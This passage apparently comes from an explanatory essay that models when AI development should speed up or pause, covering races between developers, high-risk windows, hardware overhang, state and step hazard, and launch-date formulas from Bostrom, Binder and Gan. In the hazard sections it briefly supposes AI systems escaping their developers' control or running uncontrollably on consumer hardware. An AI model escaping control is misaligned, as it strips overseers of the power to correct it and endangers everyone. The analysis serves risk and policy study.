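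Discounting therefore favors caution in that case, although it made the two developers hurry. The developers receive nothing until somebody succeeds, whereas people already have lives to lose. A failed launch takes away their next few decades, whose value discounting reduces only moderately, while a successful one adds centuries that discounting makes almost worthless. Bostrom notes that the effect reverses if superintelligence would also make each year of life much better, since impatient people would then want those better years to begin soon. Fudenberg and Koh found that impatience favors racing, because in their model a firm's profits rise as soon as its capability does, while much of what it puts at risk lies in the future.

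### Could a static model give the same answer?

One could object that the two-developer model doesn't need dates. Averaging over the possible dates gives P = p₀Q/(Q + s), which depends on total speed but not on any date. A static model could assume this formula from the start, perhaps because people make more mistakes in a fast-moving field. Without discounting, its payoffs for falling danger would all be the same as in the model with dates, and slowing down would again be worthwhile once C exceeded 0.58.

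Economists have long known that races and one-time contests can be the same game in different forms. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) linked patent races to rent-seeking contests, in which players spend resources to improve their chances of winning a prize.

The disagreement about slowing down therefore comes from what the payoffs contain, not from whether a model includes dates. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Polborn, a developer that slows down cannot make a faster rival's invention safer. In the two-developer model it can, because the danger depends on the developers' combined speed. Anyone who accepts that assumption should accept the advice that follows from it, with or without dates in the model.

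The static formula can fail when something other than speed changes. Suppose a shortage of computer chips delays both developers for a year while safety research continues, and they then race at their usual speed. The delay lowers the danger at the start of the race from 60 percent to 47 percent, and the overall chance of catastrophe from 40 percent to 31 percent. A static formula based only on speed would still give 40 percent, because the developers race as fast as they would have without the delay.

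Suppose instead that both developers halve their rates but all safety research stops. If the danger was falling only because of that research, the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent at any speed. The static formula would give 30 percent. To get these cases right, its user would have to know that slow work helped because of what people learned in the meantime, and change the formula accordingly.

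A static formula also cannot show when a developer should change speed. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) argues more generally that researchers need a dynamic framework to ask how the players' incentives in arms and technology races will change over time. In the two-developer model, suppose that nobody has succeeded yet and that developer 1 can choose its rate again for the rest of the race. If the danger has fallen to p, halving its rate is the better choice only if C exceeds 1.25/p − 1.5. A developer with a C of 1 should therefore go slowly at the start, when the danger is 60 percent, and switch to full speed after about nine months, when the danger falls below 50 percent.

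## When does speeding up move invention into a dangerous period?

In the two-developer model, the danger fell steadily, so a later invention was always safer. But danger could also rise for a few years and then fall. Suppose the danger would be 60 percent if the invention arrived between two and five years from now, and 10 percent at any other time. Those three years are a high-risk window, a period when invention would be more dangerous than before or after.

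Bringing the invention forward by one year raises the danger from 10 to 60 percent if it would otherwise arrive in five and a half years, but lowers the danger from 60 to 10 percent if it would otherwise arrive in two and a half years. Because the date is uncertain, we need to work out how extra speed changes the chance that the invention arrives during the dangerous period.

### A window that is already open

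Let Q again be the combined arrival rate of all developers, so the chance that nobody has succeeded by date t is e^(−Qt). If the dangerous window is open now and closes at t₂, the chance that the invention occurs in it is 1 − e^(−Qt₂). This chance always rises with Q, so any acceleration makes invention during the window more likely.

If the dangerous period ends in three years, the chance that invention falls within it is 26 percent when Q is 0.1, 45 percent when Q is 0.2 and 78 percent when Q is 0.5. If the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent for invention during that period and 10 percent for invention afterwards, the overall chance of catastrophe for these values of Q is 23, 33 and 49 percent.

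### A window that lies ahead

Now suppose that the window opens at a later date t₁. The invention lands in it if nobody has succeeded by t₁ but somebody has by t₂. The chance of this is

W = e^(−Qt₁) − e^(−Qt₂).

Extra speed brings some inventions forward into the window that would have come after it. It also brings some forward to before the window that would have come during it. Differentiating W shows which effect is larger:

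dW/dQ = t₂e^(−Qt₂) − t₁e^(−Qt₁).

The first term is how quickly extra speed moves probability into the window across its end, and the second is how quickly it moves probability out across its start. When Q is close to zero, the difference is close to t₂ − t₁, so extra speed makes landing in the window more likely. W peaks when the two terms are equal, which means that e^(Q(t₂ − t₁)) = t₂/t₁. Taking logarithms gives

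Q* = ln(t₂/t₁)/(t₂ − t₁).

Acceleration makes the invention more likely to arrive in the window if Q is below Q*, and less likely if Q is above it. For a window from year 2 to year 5, Q* is ln(2.5)/3, or about 0.31, which gives an expected wait of 3.3 years. The expected wait at Q* is always between t₁ and t₂.

The chance of catastrophe in the example is 10 percent plus 50 percent of W.

| Combined rate (Q) | Expected wait | Invention before window | Invention in window | Invention after window | Catastrophe |
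|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 9.5% | 12.6% | 77.9% | 16.3% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 18.1% | 21.2% | 60.7% | 20.6% |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 33.0% | 30.2% | 36.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.31 (Q*) | 3.3 years | 45.7% | 32.6% | 21.7% | 26.3% |
| 0.375 | 2.7 years | 52.8% | 31.9% | 15.3% | 26.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 63.2% | 28.6% | 8.2% | 24.3% |
| 1 | 1 year | 86.5% | 12.9% | 0.7% | 16.4% |

Doubling Q from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the chance of catastrophe from 20.6 to 25.1 percent, because many inventions that would have come after year 5 now come in the dangerous period between years 2 and 5. Raising Q from 0.375 to 0.5 lowers the chance from 26.0 to 24.3 percent, because few inventions would have come after year 5 anyway, and more now come before year 2. Speeding up, for example by hiring more researchers, is therefore harmful when the invention is far away but helpful when it is near.

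Developers who start slowly would have to accelerate a great deal to benefit. At a rate of 0.1, they would need to work about seven times as fast just to get the chance of catastrophe back down to 20.6 percent. Any smaller increase would leave them worse off than if they had not accelerated.

The advice can also reverse as time passes. Suppose developers with a combined rate of 0.375 consider accelerating to 0.5. At the start, this would lower the chance of catastrophe. But if a year passes without success, the window is only one year away, Q* has risen to 0.46, and the same acceleration would raise the chance of catastrophe slightly, from 33.2 to 33.6 percent. If they are still working when the window opens, accelerating then would raise the chance from 44 to 49 percent.

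### When a rival sets the pace

If a dangerous period lies ahead, a fast rival can reverse the advice about slowing down alone, whereas it only weakened the case for doing so when danger fell steadily. In this example, developer 1 has a rate of 0.1, and the payoffs are still 1 for the winner, 0.5 for the loser and −C for both after a catastrophe.

If developer 2 also has a rate of 0.1, developer 1 can lower the chance of catastrophe from 25.1 to 23.4 percent by halving its own rate. This is worth the lower chance of winning if C exceeds about 3.

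If developer 2 has a rate of 0.4 instead, halving developer 1's rate raises the chance of catastrophe from 24.3 to 25.1 percent and cuts developer 1's chance of winning from 20 to 11 percent. No value of C makes slowing down worthwhile here, and the more developer 1 fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry. If the combined rate is close to Q*, small changes in developer 1's speed have almost no effect on the danger, so only the chance of winning matters to developer 1.

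The more familiar objection to slowing down alone is that less careful rivals would take over. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its AI systems, Anthropic (2026) warned that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the window example, slowing down alone can increase the risk even if the rival is just as careful, because the delay moves the invention to a more dangerous date.

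A rule that slows everyone in the race can backfire for the same reason. If it halves a combined rate of 0.5, the chance of catastrophe rises from 24.3 to 26.0 percent. The rule makes the race safer only if it cuts the rate by about two thirds or more. If the danger falls steadily instead, any such slowdown helps.

All of these results depend on when the window opens and closes. If it is already open and closes in three years, developer 1 reduces the chance of a catastrophe by slowing down, even against the fast rival, but only from 48.8 to 47.0 percent.

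### Unfinished safety work

The most direct reason to expect a dangerous period is that developers may be able to build a technology before they know how to make it safe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, makes this argument in a 2026 essay on "capability restraint", meaning deliberate limits on AI development. He argues that safety research takes time, and that developers will fail to make AI safe if they don't have enough time before each new stage. He expects AI systems to do much of the research, but they will need time too.

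On this view, the dangerous period has already begun for any AI that developers could not yet control, and it ends when safety research has caught up. Speeding up invention can therefore only do harm.

The usual reply is that waiting also carries risks. Carlsmith puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, one that would destroy humanity or its future, at about 0.1 percent, and the average person's annual risk of dying at about 0.75 percent. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from AI enough to offset them. Carlsmith estimates that the danger would have to fall by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

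He therefore disagrees with people who would continue a pause until someone formally proves that AI is safe. He also criticizes those who support a pause even at a risk of 1 percent or less without asking how quickly that risk is falling.

A harder problem is making restraint last. A developer that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only for as long as the lead lasts. A wider agreement could limit computer chips, but better algorithms would gradually make those limits less effective. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half.

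Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years. He worries that enforcing this internationally could concentrate power or erase democracies' lead over authoritarian states, but he still wants governments and developers to be able to slow down if safety requires it.

A delay of a few years would be valuable if the dangerous period has already begun, but it could do harm if that period is still ahead. In the example, a two-year pause would move an invention from year 1 to year 3, which is inside the dangerous period.

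### New capabilities

A technology can be most dangerous just after it starts to work. Geist and Lohn of RAND, an American research organization, drew on workshops about AI and nuclear weapons for *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). The participants agreed that the riskiest time comes immediately after AI makes something new possible. Errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely during this "break-in period", but the risk should then fall as the systems become more reliable or people learn their limits.

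Geist and Lohn give the example of AI that tracks mobile missile launchers. Most nuclear powers like these launchers because they are hard to find. A small improvement in tracking might not let an enemy destroy them all, but it could make their owner afraid of losing them. In a crisis, the owner might then fire its missiles while it still could. Geist and Lohn suggest that states could reduce this danger by agreeing not to station weapons suited to attacking launchers near each other's launchers.

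They also warn that states may feel pressure to use AI before it is mature. A break-in period ends safely only if users wait, and competition gives them a reason not to. The period begins whenever the capability arrives, so developers who build the capability sooner bring the period forward rather than avoid it. Hurrying could help them avoid the period only if it came from a different technology with its own timetable.

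Computer security offers a recent case. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview model proved much better than earlier models at finding unknown flaws in software. Goldstein wrote in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that it was unclear whether defenders could protect vulnerable targets in time. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy likewise expected attackers to exploit years of underinvestment and unfinished repairs.

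Security flaws take time to fix, so a system that could break into other computers would probably be more dangerous now than after defenders had caught up. But defenders may never catch up if each new model finds flaws that the last one missed. In that case the danger would stay high, and delaying the system would do little to reduce it.

### Accumulated hardware

A pause could create a dangerous period of its own. Suppose governments ban more capable AI for five years while computer chips continue to improve. When the ban ends, developers could immediately use this untapped computing power, known as a hardware overhang, to train much larger systems, and AI might advance in a sudden jump. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, partly because the world would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, he adds, dangerous AI could eventually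 run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control it.

The essay *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* (2023) tested this idea by searching several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped progress and a rapid recovery followed. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. After a car with a jet engine broke the record in 1963, speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend.

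The author suggests several reasons why such recoveries are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, when American scientists ended a temporary ban on certain genetic experiments in the 1970s, they replaced it with strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers may also leave a field during a ban. And AI developers buy so many advanced chips that a pause would probably slow chip progress too.

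These examples may not tell us much about AI. A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that progress in other technologies is mostly limited by research on the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited mostly by computing power, which would continue to get cheaper during a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that an overhang does not matter if limits on computing power are stable and nobody can evade them, because developers never get the chance to use the extra computing power all at once.

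There may also be less spare hardware than before. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), AI's rapid growth after 2022 drew on a chip industry that already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. By May 2026 demand had outgrown supply so far that rental prices for four-year-old chips were rising. But these chips are largely used to run existing AI. A shortage today does not rule out an overhang later, because developers could switch some of the chips to training new systems once a pause ended.

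The window formula assumes that t₁ and t₂ stay the same whatever the developers do. This assumption fails when there is an overhang, because the pause itself creates the window, which opens when the pause ends. The length of the pause then matters less than how it ends, and lifting the limits gradually could prevent the jump.

### International tension

The same fault in an AI system may be more dangerous in some years than in others. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and reported an American attack that did not exist. Geist and Lohn note that officials might order retaliation after such a false alarm, particularly during a crisis. War or hostility could also make it harder for governments to cooperate on safety and help developers justify recklessness.

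If relations are likely to get worse for a few years and then recover, that is a possible reason for developers to finish before the dangerous period begins. However, the race can itself increase tension, and so can attempts to slow it. Bostrom suggests that AI close to human level could raise the stakes enough to trigger a major war. He also warns that a campaign for a pause could intensify competition by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance, and that an agreement could lead to accusations of cheating.

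International tension is also difficult to predict, and an error of one year can reverse the advice on whether to accelerate. Developers with a combined rate of 0.375 should accelerate to 0.5 if the dangerous period runs from year 2 to year 5, but not if it runs from year 1 to year 4.

### Other catastrophes

The world remains exposed to other disasters while it waits for safer AI. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese compares the risk from AI with these other risks. He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point.

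Some other risks, such as nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and asteroid strikes, build up with time. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese puts their total at about 0.003 percent a year. At that rate, a year's delay prevents roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds.

New technologies are a more serious concern. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, apart from AI, total about 8 percent over this century, close to his 10 percent for AI. One could therefore argue for building superintelligence first, so that it can protect people from the technologies that follow. McAleese replies that this would leave less time to make the AI safe, which could cancel the benefit. He would prefer to slow the other dangerous technologies as well.

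The timing of these dangers matters as much as their total. A risk of 8 percent spread evenly over a century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, far below the one-point annual gain that McAleese expects from safety research. If most of it fell within a decade, it would be about 0.8 points a year and nearly cancel that gain. Carlsmith considers such an increase plausible because more capable AI could make biological weapons easier to develop before defenses improve. This is his biggest doubt about the case for a delay of several years. But he notes that superintelligence might not remove such dangers right away, so hurrying might offer less protection than the argument for it assumes.

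These catastrophes may strike before the invention arrives, but unlike a high-risk window, they do not make the invention itself more dangerous. If they have a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance that one comes before the invention is 0.001/(0.001 + Q). Slowing from a Q of 0.2 to 0.1 raises this chance from about 0.5 percent to about 1 percent. In the example with a window from year 2 to year 5, the same slowdown lowers the danger from the invention by 4.5 percentage points, so the other catastrophes would need a hazard of about 1 percent a year to outweigh that reduction.

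## Does delay lower the danger or prolong it?

In the models so far, an invention does its harm, if any, when it arrives. But a technology can also be dangerous while developers are still improving it. An AI system already in use might cause a catastrophe next month even if nobody builds a better one, and each better one might be dangerous in unexpected ways. Delay gives researchers more time to make later systems safer, but it also leaves the world exposed to existing systems for longer. These effects are easiest to compare when there is only one developer.

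### State hazard and step hazard

Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard grows with the time spent at a given level of capability. An AI system that might escape its developers' control, for example, has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Step hazard comes with each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. Training a stronger system is a risk in itself because nobody yet knows how it will behave.

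Suppose a technology must pass through ten levels before it is finished. Existing systems carry a state hazard of 0.02 a month at every level, and each advance carries a step hazard of 0.03. At two months per level, the total hazard is 10 × (2 × 0.02 + 0.03) = 0.7. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), which is 50 percent here.

| Time at each level | Total time | Catastrophe, no safety learning | Catastrophe, hazards fall by 10% a month |
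|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 39% | 27% |
| 2 months | 20 months | 50% | 25% |
| 4 months | 40 months | 67% | 23% |

If researchers learn nothing about safety, slower development adds danger, because the state hazard lasts longer and the step hazard stays the same. If research lowers both hazards by 10 percent a month, slower development is slightly safer, because researchers know more by the time the later advances arrive.

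*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2026) uses the same kind of accounting, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) applies it to AI. Faster growth lowers the total danger if all of it comes from time spent at each level, and makes no difference if all of it comes from the steps between levels. Faster growth can still raise the total if the hazard from steps per unit of time rises more than in proportion to speed, so that each step becomes more dangerous. If advancing twice as fast made each step twice as dangerous, moving from two months per level to one would raise the chance of catastrophe in the example from 50 to 55 percent, even if no safety learning were lost.

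In a 2020 paper, which Bostrom summarizes, Aschenbrenner gave another reason to favor growth. A society may be able to build doomsday technologies before it is rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth shortens this "time of perils" and may improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it makes the near future riskier. This argument depends on wealth bringing protection. Faster growth helps less if protection depends mainly on researchers having years to learn how to make a technology safe.

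### A model of AI takeoff

Gan combines state hazard, step hazard and safety learning in a model of the period when AI begins to speed up its own development. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can do all of software engineering. At 1, it outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S),

where h(F) is the state hazard at capability F, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and the pace is the gain in capability per month. S is safety knowledge, and each additional 0.69 of it halves both hazards.

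The developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan counts hazard only until F reaches 1, assuming that AI this capable could help keep its successors safe if it is still under control.

The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the main ones from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. In the worked example from the group's *How to Pace the US Frontier* (2026), takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which is a total hazard of 1.39. The chance falls to about 40 percent under a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

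Gan modeled this regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues but computing power does not grow. This pause lowers the probability from 75 to 40 percent if each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The strength of safety research in the model therefore depends on the AI Futures Project's judgment and on Gan's interpretation of it.

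Gan also assumed that state and step hazard contribute equally at full speed, and that three quarters of the total comes in the upper half of the capability range. Because AI speeds up its own development, the developer covers that half in the last three months.

### The value of a month

Suppose that the developer stops advancing for a month but continues its safety research. The pace is zero, so there is no step hazard, but the current system still carries a state hazard. Call this hazard w. Meanwhile, research adds an amount m to safety knowledge, which lowers every later hazard by a fraction of about m. If A is the total hazard still ahead, the pause saves about mA and costs w. The value of a month is therefore

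mA − w.

At the start, A is 1.39, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so the value of a month is about 0.117. A one-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent. A twelve-month pause lowers the total hazard by 0.875, which is less than twelve times the reduction from one month, because each month of research leaves less hazard for the next to remove.

The value changes as development proceeds. The figures below follow from Gan's formulas, with the usual amount of safety research during the pause.

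| Date of pause | Hazard still ahead | Removed by a month's learning | Added by a month's waiting | Value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value turns negative just before month 16. By then the current system is dangerous to keep running, and new knowledge has less future hazard to reduce. Moving the computing power from capability to safety research during the pause roughly doubles the rate of learning, but this postpones the point at which the value turns negative by less than a month.

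A developer can also delay the end of takeoff by working more slowly throughout. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which uses the same model, cutting the share of computing power for capability research from 50 to 25 percent lengthens takeoff from 18 to about 22 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent. The delay is fairly short because computing power keeps growing, so a slower developer reaches the later levels with more of it.

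At full speed, an extra month gained in this way lowers total hazard by 10.8 percentage points through added knowledge and raises it by 2.6 through longer exposure, for a net reduction of about 8.3 points after rounding. The increase from exposure is larger than for a pause at the start because a slower developer also spends more time at the dangerous later levels.

If takeoff would last only nine months at full speed, the gain from knowledge is almost the same, at 11.0 points, but the loss from exposure rises to 6.4 points. The same 75 percent chance of catastrophe is spread over half the time, so each month at a given level is more dangerous. A developer that expects a very fast takeoff therefore gains less from slowing down slightly.

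The value of a month also depends on the split between state and step hazard. If state hazard makes up a quarter of the total at full speed instead of half, the value rises to about 9 points. If it makes up three quarters, the value falls to about 7. A lower overall risk reduces the value roughly in proportion. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is closer to some forecasters' estimates, the value is 1.7 points.

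If safety research produces no learning, an extra month only adds exposure to danger, so its value is negative at every research share. In Gan's example, a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power stretches takeoff from 18 to 30 months. Without safety learning, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

### When a pause helps without any learning

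A complete stop can have a different effect from slow work, even if researchers learn nothing about safety. Suppose the developer pauses for 12 months at the start, while computing power quadruples, and then puts the usual half of it into capability research. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power for research doubles the speed of that research, so after the pause the developer passes through the first levels in half the usual time and the last ones in about three quarters of the usual time.

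Waiting adds 12 months of exposure to a fairly safe system, which raises total hazard by 0.028. The faster work afterwards reduces it by 0.201, because the developer spends less time with more dangerous systems. Overall, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points.

If the same pause begins at month 15, it raises the chance by 7.7 points. The developer then holds a much more dangerous system for a year, which adds about 0.62 to the total hazard, while the later speed-up removes only about 0.25. The two effects are equal for a pause that begins at month 12.8.

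This benefit assumes that catching up quickly adds no risk of its own. In Gan's formula, advancing twice as fast doubles the step hazard per month but halves the time it lasts, so the total risk from the step is unchanged. If step hazard rose more steeply with speed, a possibility Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider, the rush after a pause could cancel the benefit or make the pause harmful. The hardware overhang in the previous section raises the same concern.

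### Pausing early or late

Researchers usually learn something from safety research, and they may learn more when they can study stronger systems. Lessons from early systems may also become less useful as AI changes. Both are reasons to pause later, but developers would then build the systems that come before the pause with less protection.

Gan compares two pauses of equal length, starting at dates t₁ and t₂. After either pause, the developer repeats the rest of the original path at its original pace, without using its extra computing power to catch up. The later pause leaves less total hazard if

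∫ from t₂ to T of λ(u)[e^(−z₁(u)) − e^(−z₂(u))] du > ∫ from t₁ to t₂ of λ(u)[1 − e^(−z₁(u))] du + E₂ − E₁.

T is the end of takeoff, and λ(u) is the hazard at date u on the original path. z₁(u) and z₂(u) are the extra knowledge from the early and late pauses, respectively, that is still useful at date u. E₁ and E₂ are the total hazards during those pauses.

The left side is the extra protection that the later pause gives after t₂. The right side contains the protection lost between the two dates and the added danger of pausing with a more capable system. The table shows the results for a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its capability research to safety.

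| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Catastrophe if the pause comes at once | Catastrophe with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples by the end | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples by the end | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if safety research becomes more productive over time and early knowledge also loses its value. If early knowledge keeps its value, even a threefold rise in research productivity does not justify waiting. When both conditions hold, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2, when capability has covered less than a fifth of its range. Waiting until then lowers the risk by only about three percentage points compared with pausing at once.

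A slower takeoff favors later pauses. If takeoff would last 36 months at full speed, the best time to start pausing in the last case is month 26, and waiting until then lowers the risk by about six points. Even if productivity stays constant, losing half the early knowledge moves the best start to month 21.

### Learning first and then replaying development

Gan considers two promises a regulator might make to limit both danger and delay. The first is that the hazard across the industry will never exceed about 4.9 percent a month. The second is that no advance in capability will come more than 12 months late, which is meant to stop a foreign rival from catching up.

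The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard about 57 times the limit, so research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the developer puts all its computing power into safety. The developer therefore needs at least 17.2 months, and it has 30, counting the permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as in Gan's scenario, even 30 months would be too short, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any policy.

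Gan proposes that the developer spend a year working only on safety and then follow its original development path exactly one year late. Because its computing power will have quadrupled by then, development will take an eighth of that power instead of half, and the developer can put the rest into safety research.

This policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as in the scenario. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that level of productivity and 2 percent at the level Gan assumed. But customers receive no service for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can be sure of the assumed productivity, it can use a version of the policy that needs only 7.5 months of initial learning. Customers then lose 4.1 percent of that value, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

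Both versions rely on knowledge from early safety research to protect later systems. If half of that knowledge is lost by the end of takeoff, safety research must be about 7 percent more productive than Gan assumed for the policy to work.

A limit on monthly hazard can raise the total risk if it keeps the developer at dangerous levels for too long. Gan tests a rule that slows development just enough to stay within the limit. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the rule delays takeoff by 25 months and raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 82 percent. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the delay is 52 months and the chance rises to 95 percent.

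For these comparisons, Gan adjusted the hazards so that full speed always carried a 75 percent risk. Without that adjustment, full speed is more dangerous when safety research is less productive, and the rule lowers the risk at half the assumed productivity but still raises it at a quarter.

### Choosing a launch date

The same balance between learning and exposure appears in simpler models with a single launch. Gan credits the condition to Binder and Bostrom. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the background risks that build up before launch.

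Suppose the background hazard is b a year and the danger at launch is p(t). The chance of surviving both is e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t)). Waiting helps as long as the chance of a safe launch, 1 − p, grows at a proportional rate greater than b. If p falls at a constant proportional rate s, it is best to launch when p reaches b/(b + s). The two developers in an earlier section waited until the danger fell to r/(r + s), which is the same formula with their discount rate r in place of the background hazard.

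If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and the danger starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about 38 years. By then the danger is below 1 percent.

Bostrom arrives at a much shorter wait because he counts a different harm, the deaths that occur during the delay. He takes a person-affecting standpoint, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and slow the aging that kill most of them. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

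Let m₀ be people's annual chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ their chance after a successful launch. If life also becomes better, write q₀ and q₁ for its quality before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if the probability of catastrophe is below

1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

The 97 percent threshold in an earlier section assumes a life expectancy of 40 years before a launch and 1,400 after it. The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

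To choose a date, Bostrom considers how many years people can expect to live if the launch comes at time t. With equal quality of life before and after, this is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p(t))/m₁.

The first term is the years people live before the launch. In the second, e^(−m₀t) is the chance that a person survives until the launch, 1 − p(t) is the chance that it succeeds, and 1/m₁ is life expectancy afterwards. If the danger falls at a constant rate s, the best time to launch is when it reaches

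p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

Because m₁ is very small, this condition is nearly the same as Binder's, with ordinary mortality in place of background catastrophes. At a life expectancy of 40 years, m₀ is 2.5 percent a year, 25 times the background hazard in the previous example. If the danger falls by 10 percent a year, it is therefore best to launch when the danger is about 19 percent instead of waiting until it is below 1 percent.

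The next table gives more of Bostrom's results, without discounting or any change in the quality of life.

| Annual fall in danger | Danger today 5% | Danger today 20% | Danger today 80% | Danger today 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 15.9 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 4.6 years | Wait 4.9 years |
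| 90% | Wait 8.2 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.9 years | Wait 2.0 years |

If safety research is fast enough, even people who think a launch today would almost certainly kill everyone should want to launch within a few years. They should wait for decades only if the danger is very high and falls slowly.

### Whose interests count?

The most important objection to this argument is that Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to the future generations a catastrophe would prevent from existing. He leaves the broader question for later work, but notes his 2003 argument that very long delays could be justified if they lowered existential risk. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would find Binder's calculation more relevant and would accept a much longer wait.

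The interests of people alive today also differ. Old or seriously ill people may not survive a long delay, while young people can wait for a safer launch. Poor or unhappy people have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off generally favors an earlier date. He considers the opposite view, that a person who has lived about 70 years has already had a full life, but thinks it reflects the poor health and loneliness that often come with old age today.

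Another objection is that people may not want to gamble their lives on a chance of living for centuries. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. Bostrom allows for this by making each additional year worth somewhat less than the one before. If the danger starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the discount rate is 3 percent, and life is twice as good after success, this adjustment lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

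The size of the promised benefit matters more. Without discounting, and for the same danger, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 9.4 years if success would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, and about 19.5 years if it would raise it to only 60.

### A short pause just before launch

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by a slowdown as researchers solve the easier problems.

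In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the danger falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the danger falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. A danger of 50 percent today would be about 39 percent when AGI arrives. He finds that the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years, until the two fastest phases are over and the danger is about 20 percent. If the danger today is 20 percent instead of 50, the best pause is a little over nine months.

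Bostrom finds that if people could also choose when AGI arrives, they should often build it sooner and then pause. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the scenario where the danger starts at 50 percent, the best choice would be to get AGI immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. The danger at launch would be about 26 percent instead of 20, because researchers would lose the five years of work before AGI. This choice is still better in Bostrom's model because far fewer people would die while waiting.

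Tests can make the length of the pause depend on what researchers find. In Bostrom's model, a dangerous system is more likely to fail the tests, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent danger from a 20 percent one. If decision-makers start out very unsure how dangerous the system is, the tests lengthen the average pause in the five-year scenario from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average danger at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, in which AGI already exists, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because people can launch sooner when the results are good.

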